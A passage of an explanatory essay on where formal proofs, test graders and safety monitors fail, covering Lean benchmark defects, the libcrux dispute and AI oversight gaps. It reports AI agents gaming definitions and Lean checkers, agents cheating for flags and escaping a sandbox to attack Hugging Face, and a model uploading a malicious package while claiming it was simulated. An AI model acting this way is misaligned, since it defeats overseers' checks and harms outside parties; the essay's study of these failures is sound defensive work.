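| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, 2023 version of one port | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, current version of that port | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

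ProverBench looks far worse than the rest because 199 of its findings concern files that assume something without proof, which a solver could cite instead of proving it. Without those findings, every version has fewer than three certified defects per hundred problems. The true share of faulty statements could be much higher, because these programs can't compare a Lean statement with the English original.

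Most of the other findings are only warnings, and many are false alarms. Between the two versions of the miniF2F port, the number of certified defects fell by half while the total number of findings rose. On ProverBench, an AI model that read the surrounding code could dismiss 35 percent of the findings without dismissing any that the researchers had confirmed.

The researchers also asked AI models to compare the Lean statements with the English ones. On 92 problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only about a quarter of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may well do better.

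To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 20 provably defective problems by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers' pass rates on ProofNet fell when the researchers used the repaired versions.

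The certified errors alone probably don't change most rankings much. The programs found counterexamples to 55 statements in FormalMath, or about 1 percent, so even a perfect prover would score roughly 99 percent. This limit hardly matters for a prover that solves a third of the problems, but it does matter when the best models score within a few points of it.

A strong prover can also reveal a bad statement by proving it too easily. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's open problems. The Lean statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. This warning works only if someone knows the problem should be hard.

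### Thirty-four of 71 tasks

Gusev and Bernal Neira also report that a swarm of AI research agents got 34 of its 71 Lean tasks accepted by taking a shortcut in a definition. They take the figure from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri, Logan Cross and colleagues.

According to their summary, the definition let agents complete a task without proving the intended claim, but the summary doesn't include the definition itself. As an invented example, suppose the task is to prove that a route planner always finds a shortest route, and the file defines a shortest route as one that is no longer than any route on a list of alternatives. If the list is empty, every route meets the definition, so the proof takes one line.

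Lean's list of axioms doesn't reveal the shortcut, because it changes what the theorem means without using a suspicious axiom. Gusev and Bernal Neira contrast this with another study, in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they contained `sorry`, which the list does reveal.

The number 34 may also make the behaviour look more widespread than it was. If the tasks shared one faulty definition, finding the flaw once could have been enough for all of them.

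*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) names two ways to hide the hard part of a theorem. The prover can add it to the theorem's assumptions, which the paper calls "hypothesis laundering", or move it into a definition written for the project, which it calls "definition drift". For example, an agent asked to prove that an estimate converges to the true value could define a "regular" estimate as one that converges to that value, and then prove the theorem for regular estimates. Someone who read the theorem without checking the definition of "regular" would not see that it assumes convergence.

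Agents also make such mistakes in projects that people supervise closely. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) lists 13 kinds of mismatch between formal and intended statements, all from work that the project had accepted and later had to undo. People also write loose statements. *SaltBench* (2026) examined 30 failures in a test of AI-written specifications and traced 17 of them to the human-written specifications used for comparison. One of these placed no requirement on lists with fewer than two numbers.

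### A verified program on an unverified runtime

A theorem about software can be exactly right and still leave out much of what runs. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompress it, you get the original back.

This theorem alone would also hold for a program that copied its input without compressing it. It also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't make, such as files from an attacker. Lean-zip has proofs of other properties, but they all concern compression and decompression.

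Kiran Gopinathan describes a test of lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack it. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code almost 106 million times. They found two faults outside the proofs but no memory errors in the Lean code itself.

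One was in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$ bytes. This sum wraps round at $2^{64}$, as the numbers in the small circuit did at 13, so if $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct.

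The other fault was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The code read a file's size from the archive's header and tried to reserve that much memory without first checking the file's real size. A 156-byte archive with a header that listed a size of several exabytes could crash the program.

Gopinathan considers the clean result for the verified code the more remarkable finding, and compares it with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. That study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. The comparison is fair, but the fuzzing mainly targeted crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The test therefore doesn't show how much the proofs contributed to the clean result.

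Other projects try to leave less of the system outside the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The scope is still limited, and some of the proofs rule out memory crashes only in single-threaded test programs and for inputs up to a set size.

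### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software. Its developers write most of the newer code in Rust and translate it into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. They have proved many of the core modules correct, but not the whole library.

In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that Cryspen's libcrux library produced different keys from the same starting value on different computers. The cause was an unverified routine that ran only on processors without certain instructions. In February 2026, the firm Symbolic Software published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, which described further bugs in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. One was a message counter that could wrap round to 0 and reuse a number that must never repeat. The firm accused Cryspen of marketing libcrux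 as verified when much of it wasn't.

Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledging two of the bugs and placing both in unverified code. One was in the routine that Valsorda's report had exposed, and the other was in a wrapper around older code. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", Bhargavan wrote, but argued that users must also trust the compilers, the system libraries and F* itself, and that unverified parts need ordinary testing and review. Bhargavan also acknowledged that specifications can be wrong. In nine years of work on HACL*, an older library that libcrux draws on, the developers had twice found errors in the specifications they were proving the code against.

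Symbolic Software then looked at the verified part and, in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is Cryspen), reported three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys. One was a rounding mistake. To round a division to the nearest whole number, you add half the divisor before dividing. The specification divided by a power of 2 but added half of 3,329, a number from a neighbouring formula. As a result, decompressing 0 gave 832 instead of 0 in one setting. Another specification left out a step of the encryption, and a lemma claimed that numbers up to 4,095 would fit into a single bit.

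The Rust code did the rounding and the encryption correctly, so any attempt to prove that it matched the faulty specifications should have failed and revealed the mistakes. According to Symbolic Software, nobody saw a failure because Cryspen's default settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the modules as fully verified.

Bhargavan's claim is defensible if "verified code" means running code whose proofs F* has checked. But a customer would reasonably have relied on the status page, and by that standard Symbolic Software did find errors in the verified part. Bhargavan wrote before these three errors became public, and said that Cryspen had begun to make its documentation more precise.

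Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported another error, in the specifications for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A definition that was supposed to multiply $x$ by $y$ multiplied $x$ by itself. The firm concluded that F* would accept incorrect code as correct. That probably overstates the practical danger, because the settings hid this definition from the automatic prover, which worked from separate axioms describing ordinary multiplication. Most proofs would therefore have worked as intended. Still, the definition contradicts the axioms, so together they are an unsound basis for proofs.

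The same post describes a signature verifier with a faulty size check. For one version of ML-DSA, the standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if any of its numbers reaches 130,994, but a doubled constant had raised that limit to 262,066. The numbers can't go above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. As with the missing constraint in Orchard, honest users would never have noticed, because honest signers stay below the correct limit. The faulty code was outside the verified part. Cryspen fixed it in March and credited the finder.

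*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the affair, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software had an interest in the outcome because it sells audits, and it has since released a competitor to one of Cryspen's libraries, but its reports quote the faulty lines, so anyone can check them. The paper also compares libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library. It found the same types of failure in both, but it also found that the developers differed in how well they documented the limits and whether they ran the proofs routinely.

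### Is it enough to read the statement?

Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that someone has to compare a formal statement with the intended claim. They argue that this is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the ideal case for checking that the right statement was proved. Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long, but the statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A mathematician who has never used Lean could learn to read the statement in an afternoon.

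Software rarely has such short statements. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's code in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of processor instructions, which people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 130 hours to read those 26,000 lines and about sixteen working years to read the proofs. Reading the specifications is the better use of time, but it still takes several weeks of demanding work. The difference in length can also be much smaller. CompCert has about 4,000 lines defining what its programming languages mean and 32,000 lines of proof (Donaldson, 2026).

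Long chains of definitions are hard to get right, because one mistake anywhere in the chain can change the theorem. If a statement depends on a hundred definitions, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 percent.

Definitions from Mathlib are less likely to be wrong, because thousands of theorems already use them and an error would probably have made some familiar result impossible to prove. A new definition written for a single project hasn't been tested this way. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on new definitions, particularly those the prover wrote. The argument that statements are easy to read holds for a classic theorem stated in Mathlib's terms, but it is weak for a new theory or a large program.

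Experts can misjudge even a short statement. One of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main examples is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map on a vector space $V$. It asks for a subspace of $V$ that the map sends onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the map's kernel, the set of vectors it sends to zero. The textbook assumes that $V$ is finite-dimensional, and the Lean version doesn't. The researchers write that the theorem needs this assumption to be true. In standard mathematics it doesn't, because the kernel has a complement in a space of any dimension, and that complement has the required properties. The Lean statement was therefore true, and more general than the textbook's. The auditors misjudged the effect of the missing assumption even though they had only a few lines of Lean to read, with the English version next to them.

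## AI graders, proof rewards and proofs of inference

A reviewer who reads a formal statement may misjudge it. When a checker supplies rewards during AI training, there is often no reviewer, and each pass or fail influences what the model does next. Developers also use such checks to accept finished work and to support claims that their models are safe. Some of these checks can fail in almost the same ways as the verifiers in Zcash or Lean, and people use others even though they routinely make mistakes.

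### Lean proofs with missing parts

A proof checker is an appealing source of rewards because it can judge any number of attempts without human help and should pass only those that prove the formal statement. An audit from August 2026 shows how an attempt can pass without proving the statement, even when the kernel works.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a system that uses AI models to suggest intermediate steps, rate those suggestions, and write complete Lean proofs based on them. Kimina Lean Server compiles each proof and checks it for `sorry`. The system uses the share of proofs that pass as a reward, which it adds to the rating. It then makes more attempts on branches with high average rewards, so if the checker wrongly passes proofs from a branch, the system tries that branch more often.

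The two researchers had Lean list the axioms behind every proof the server had accepted. Some depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands in for a missing proof. The tactic `apply?` could leave a goal unproved without producing the `sorry` that the server checked for. DeepSeek, which made one of the models, had already reported that its model exploited this behaviour in an older version of Lean.

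The wrong passes all came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems. The table compares it with Goedel, another model:

| Model and method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved, according to the server | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
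| DeepSeek, guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel, guided search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Goedel, guided search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

With guided search, DeepSeek's model solved far fewer problems than Goedel after the audit, although it had appeared to solve more. The audit also confirmed only one of the five extra solutions gained by going from 32 to 128 independent attempts. Vamshi and Yang don't blame their search method for the wrong passes, and at 128 attempts the audit removed about the same share of solutions with it as without it.

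Lean's kernel did nothing wrong here. It reports `sorryAx` to anyone who asks, but the server didn't ask. The case therefore has more in common with Cryspen's status page, which listed unchecked proofs as verified, than with the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof. It was also easy to correct, because the proofs were still there and the researchers could check them again. (This is the audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite for its 19 rejected proofs out of 44.)

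The models in this study didn't change during the search, so removing the bad proofs from the count was enough to correct the results. If a developer had used the same server to reward a model in training, a later audit could remove the bad proofs but not what the model had learned from being rewarded for them.

### A bet on expert review

Printing the axioms exposes this fault in seconds. Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256, payable to charity, on whether people could miss a subtler fault.

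The pessimist wins the bet if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and appears to settle a significant question. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing the proof, and it must still take them or others 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw can be an exploit of a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

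The pessimist argues that AI companies have a commercial incentive to train models on formal proof, because it is the best supply of tasks that a machine can grade, and that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs on request or found some while trying to get a reward, so this training may already have produced kernel exploits. Both bettors regard the outcome as dangerous. A model that has learned to defeat both the kernel and the company's monitors would probably be good at fooling people too.

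The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but is more confident that people would notice. The file that Comparator exports contains no executable code, so experts can safely take a suspicious proof apart and examine it with any tools they like. An exploit that the kernel accepts often breaks something else. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz exploit as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Exploits also tend to need unusual commands, which a text search can find. The optimist is less comfortable about exploits hidden in a hundred million lines of generated code, and admits to having thought less about misleading statements.

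That admission weakens the optimist's case quite a lot, because a misleading statement is enough to win the bet. Tools for inspecting a strange proof don't help if the proof is valid but the theorem is subtly misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues misjudged a theorem a few lines long even though they were looking for mistakes.

Even if the optimist wins the bet, the danger may be greater than that outcome suggests. The bet covers only proofs of significant results, which attract scrutiny from suspicious experts that a false lemma in an unremarkable project wouldn't get.

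### Tests that wrong answers can pass

Most work has no formal statement to prove, so developers grade it with tests. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, an AI agent receives a report of a fault in a real software project and writes a patch. If the patched program passes a set of tests, the agent gets credit. Passing shows that the program behaves correctly on those tests, but users take it to mean that the agent fixed the fault.

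In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. They asked whether each task could be solved only with the skill it was meant to measure, and whether a pass showed that the agent had completed the task. Seven had problems of the first kind and seven had problems of the second. The researchers then ran experiments to confirm the flaws and measure their effects.

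The benchmark τ-bench tests AI customer service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the ticket unchanged, so it passes too. Researchers built an agent that never replied, and it passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, had passed 35 percent.

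KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed too many cases. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a common function called ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a tester tries only negative numbers, a program that always returns 0 passes every test. Testing more negative numbers would never expose the error, just as honest payments could never expose the missing constraint in Orchard.

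The faults in SWE-bench were less dramatic. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found that the original tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2 percent) in SWE-bench Verified, a set that 93 experienced engineers had already checked by hand. The software that read the test results also had errors. Small faults can matter a good deal when the leading agents have similar scores. According to Zhu and colleagues, such errors had made 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

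Both audits are from 2025 and mainly measure how often a grader accepts bad work, regardless of the agent's intent. An agent that looks for ways to cheat will probably get more bad work past the same grader, so a grader that is adequate for one model could be quite inadequate for another.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. To pass, an agent had to return a flag, which is secret text it was supposed to obtain by completing the task. A correct flag shows that the agent has the text, but not how it got it. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that most of the agents had obtained their flags by cheating. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the real internet.

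### An error rate is different from a hole

The main difference between the graders used in AI and the verifiers in the earlier cases is that a test-based grader is not expected to be perfect, whereas a proof checker is meant to have no wrong passes. If 5 percent of a grader's passes are wrong, a developer can still use it to tell a good agent from a poor one, and can estimate the error rate by asking people to check a sample. This difference limits how far the comparison goes.

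Ordinary proofs almost never trigger a kernel bug, but someone who knows how to exploit it can get a false proof accepted every time, so it doesn't behave like a small error rate. A developer who checked a random sample of Mathlib theorems by hand would probably find no mistakes, and would learn nothing about what the kernel accepts from a dishonest prover. Sampling works much better for a statistical grader, as long as future answers resemble the sample.

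In training, they stop resembling it. Suppose a grader accepts 2 percent of bad answers, and a model produces 100 bad answers that the grader judges independently. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

When the developer rewards the model for a bad answer that passed, the model produces more answers like it, so the share of bad answers that pass rises even though nobody has changed the grader. After enough training, the original 2 percent is no longer a useful guide, and the model has something close to a reliable way to get bad answers past the grader.

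A bug in a proof assistant's kernel is easier to fix than a language model's grading errors, though. The bug has a definite cause, and once developers have fixed it, they can recheck every stored proof. A language model used as a grader may have no faulty line to correct. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring such a grader's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it. The results give the developer an estimate of the grader's reliability, but only for the kinds of answers tested.

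### What a proof of inference shows

A customer who pays for an expensive AI model can't easily tell whether the answer came from a cheaper one. A proof of inference is meant to show which model produced it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The developers turn the model's arithmetic into a circuit, and the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input, without having to reveal the weights.

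The proof covers only what the circuit includes. A guide by the security company Cantina, written with the blockchain project ZKsync, lists several things that developers can leave out. A proof has to refer to the commitment, because a model's name doesn't identify its weights. It also has to cover how the input was prepared. Language models work with numbers, so other software first splits the customer's text into pieces and converts them to numbers. If the circuit starts from those numbers, the proof doesn't show that they came from the customer's text.

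Rounding causes another mismatch, because models normally use fractions and circuits work with whole numbers. For example, a filter might look for two warning signs in a message, add 0.6 for each and block the message if the total reaches 1.5. A message with both signs scores 1.2 and gets through. If the developer rounds each 0.6 up to 1 for the circuit, the same message scores 2, and the provider can prove that the filter blocks it. As with a wrong definition, the proof is valid but the statement it proves is wrong, here because it describes a slightly different filter from the one in use.

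Proofs of inference also depend on the soundness of the proof system. Cantina describes two bugs from 2025 that arose outside proofs of inference but involve operations neural networks use constantly. One was in Polygon's zkEVM, which proves that Ethereum programs ran correctly. To check a division, the code required the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, to equal the original number. It should also have required the remainder to be smaller than the divisor, but it compared the remainder with the original number instead. It would therefore have accepted 9 remainder 11 as the answer to 101 divided by 10. A model that runs on rounded numbers has to divide after many of its multiplications to keep the results in range, so a similar mistake in its circuit would let the prover choose among several results.

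The other bug was in Plonky2, a library for building proofs. Circuits often handle a complicated function by storing its permitted input-output pairs in a table. When a table wasn't the right length, Plonky2 filled the empty space in a way that could add the pair (0, 0). This would be harmless for ReLU, which equals 0 at 0. But the exponential function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, equals 1 at 0, so a circuit with the faulty table could also have accepted 0 there. The repaired library fills the space by repeating a pair already in the table.

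OtterSec reported that Expander failed to bind its public inputs. This failure would be even more serious, because the public inputs in a proof of inference include the prompt or the answer. But a fault in a proof of inference could be easier to find than Orchard's was. A provider could let an auditor rerun some queries on the committed weights and compare the answers, whereas nobody could look inside Orchard's payments.

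Even a flawless proof of inference doesn't show that the model is safe, since a provider can also prove that a dangerous model gave a dangerous answer. The proof could still help with oversight if evaluators had tested a model with the same cryptographic commitment, because it would show that the answer came from the model they tested. Its value for oversight would then depend on how good their tests were.

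### Monitors that were not running

AI companies also rely on monitors that watch models as they work. The absence of an alarm usually counts as a pass, but it means little if the monitor isn't running.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models without this protection.

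The closest match among the earlier cases is zcashd, which skipped the turnstile check whenever it had lost track of a pool's balance. In both systems, the part that should have raised an alarm had stopped working, so everything looked normal.

Anthropic could find out more about what had happened than the Zcash developers could, because it still had the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is much better evidence than the absence of any trace in Orchard, but it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, because Anthropic was using a statistical grader in place of the monitor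 that had been off.

The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but concluded that other faults of this kind were now more likely to exist. In February, it had rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. It has since raised that rating to low.

A second failure involved test environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, they were connected to the real internet.

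The first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The AI agent used to locate the relevant transcripts missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

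Finding the four known incidents again is a small test of the search. A search that detects half of all such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, so this one probably detects more than half. A search that detects 80 percent would find all four about 41 percent of the time, so this one could still miss one incident in five. The test is even weaker if the known incidents influenced how the company designed the search.

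US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had begun reviewing transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter says the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed even longer, for about seven months. The complaint is fair as far as these incidents go, because a rival's disclosure and a request from an outside evaluator led to their discovery.

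One of the incidents also bears on whether monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in the environment that it wasn't. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make this evidence plainer, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A monitor looking for stated plans to hurt real people could have found none in the original reasoning. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but unlike a zero-knowledge proof or a Lean proof, it doesn't have to match the computation behind the action.

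Training can weaken this evidence further. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other failures that the company disclosed, including many cases in which graders saw the model's reasoning during training. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The list also includes an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

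Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. These measures should help more when a monitor is off than when it is running and misses something.

### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on many pieces of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Monitoring supports only part of the argument.

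In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

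That last doubt affects how strongly a reassuring result counts as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't put a figure on it, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Anthropic's methods would return "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk really is low. If they would also return "low" 20 percent of the time when the risk is higher, that result multiplies the odds in favour of low risk by 0.95/0.20, or nearly five. If they would return it 80 percent of the time when the risk is higher, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. If they would return "low" equally often either way, the result would be no evidence about the risk.

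The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to review the draft. The model spent only 24 minutes on the review, but it had more to go on than METR because it could read internal documents, Slack channels and code. The Next Web reports that it began by pointing out its conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Neither review combined METR's independence with Mythos 5's access. Their agreement that the evidence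 was weaker than it looked deserves more weight than either one's agreement that the risk was low.

### What a safety proof takes for granted

Formal proof is a possible replacement for all this judgement. Kang and Kim argue that only a proof can establish that a system is safe on every input, and then ask what such a proof depends on.

Their argument starts from the difference between showing that a system is unsafe and showing that it is safe. One input that breaks the system is enough to show that it is unsafe, and anyone can confirm the result by running the system on that input. Logicians call the claim that a system is unsafe Σ1 (sigma-one). The claim that it is safe is Π1 (pi-one), meaning that it covers every input and every number of steps. Passed tests establish that claim only if they are known to cover every case.

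A better AI attacker can find more violations, but it doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a search tool tries a limited number of inputs on each program and reports "no violation found" if none causes a violation. Kang and Kim prove that it will give this answer for infinitely many unsafe programs, so the answer doesn't prove that a program is safe. If the tool were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store those exceptions in a table, and the tool and table together would correctly decide whether each program is safe. Alan Turing's work on computability rules out such a method.

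A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. But a memory of only 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than anyone could check one by one.

A proof avoids the problem by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a program's counter starts at 0 and adds either 2 or 4 at each step, and the program is unsafe if the counter ever reaches 7. A tester could run it for years without covering every sequence of steps. A proof only needs to show that the counter starts even and that adding 2 or 4 keeps it even. Since 7 is odd, the counter can never reach it.

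Kang and Kim say four further things must be true for such a proof to guarantee that a real system is safe. The verifier must be sound, and Lean's kernel at times was not. The mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent. The formal definition of safety must mean what people think it means. And the mathematical model must match the system people actually run.

The second condition is probably the least worrying. If a proved safety claim were false, the system would fail in some finite run. The theory could prove that this run exists by calculating it step by step, so it would prove both the claim and its negation. Consistency is therefore enough for this kind of claim. Every proof in the same theory depends on that assumption, which logicians have studied for about a century.

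The fourth condition failed in the July incident. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, treating its package registry as a way to fetch software. The registry could also be made to send requests to other servers, which let the agents escape. There was no formal proof, but Kang and Kim point out that one based on the same assumption about the registry could have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

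Under their strict standard, a claim without a proof has no assurance. Developers who have to make decisions today will reasonably give some weight to good tests, especially tests that have caught real faults before. But the distinction does show where proofs can help, because the argument requires a rule for checking whether any finite run contains a violation. Developers can write such a rule for "no program in this environment contacts an outside server", but nobody knows how to write one for "this model never misleads its overseers". For that claim, developers still have to rely on graders and monitors that are sometimes wrong.

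## How to audit a verifier

An auditor with limited time should usually examine the verifier before the prover. Nethermind's *who verifies the zk verifier* explains that a dishonest prover can't get a false claim past a correct verifier, and can at worst stop the system from making progress. The same is true of tactics and kernels in a proof assistant.

### Submitting work that should fail

The simplest test is to submit bad certificates on purpose and see whether any pass. Suppose a checker passes 1 percent of them. The chance that a series of tests misses the problem is

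$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If an AI grader wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad answers, a test with 100 bad answers will miss the fault 37 percent of the time, and a test with 300 will miss it 5 percent of the time. A few hundred bad answers are enough to expose such a grader, and far fewer are enough for a worse one. An agent that never replied passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, so trying it on ten random tasks would have exposed the grading fault more than 99 percent of the time.

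The calculation holds only if the tester's bad certificates resemble the ones that get through. If only a specially crafted input triggers the flaw, ordinary bad certificates will almost never expose it, and 300 million tests are hardly more likely to find it than 300. *Lean4Lean* adds that soundness bugs usually occur in poorly tested places, because the developer never considered that kind of error.

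Collecting past exploits lets developers test for errors that others have already found. The Lean Kernel Arena offers its 97 invalid proofs as a small download for anyone writing a kernel. It ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject and how fast they run.

A tester also has to distinguish a rejection from a crash. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site records every failure of that kernel as a rejection. A crash doesn't certify anything false, but it doesn't show that the kernel detected the error. A slightly different exploit might avoid the crash and pass.

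The tests need testing too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of checkers that AI agents wrote and tested. A reviewer put 18 deliberate errors into one of the programs that read the checkers' input, and the agents' tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have let a checker certify false claims, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18 errors.

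### Searching for two answers to one question

For circuits, an auditor can do better than guess at bad certificates. If a circuit should give one output for each input, the auditor can search for two witnesses with the same input and different outputs. In the modulo-13 circuit, this means writing the constraints twice, with the same number of violations $x$ but separate helpers and outputs:

$$pass_1 = 1 - x \cdot v_1 \qquad x \cdot pass_1 = 0$$

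$$pass_2 = 1 - x \cdot v_2 \qquad x \cdot pass_2 = 0$$

The auditor then adds the condition that $pass_1$ and $pass_2$ differ, and looks for a solution.

The intact circuit has no solution in which the two outputs differ. Subtracting one of the right-hand equations from the other gives $x \cdot (pass_1 - pass_2) = 0$, so if the outputs differ, $x$ must be 0. But then both left-hand equations give an output of 1, which makes the outputs equal. This argument covers every possible input, and it also works with Circom's 77-digit prime, where random testing was hopeless.

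Without the right-hand equations, a solution exists. For $x = 3$, the helper 9 gives an output of 0 and the helper 0 gives an output of 1. The search has to compare outputs rather than whole witnesses, because even the intact circuit accepts any helper when $x$ is 0, which is harmless.

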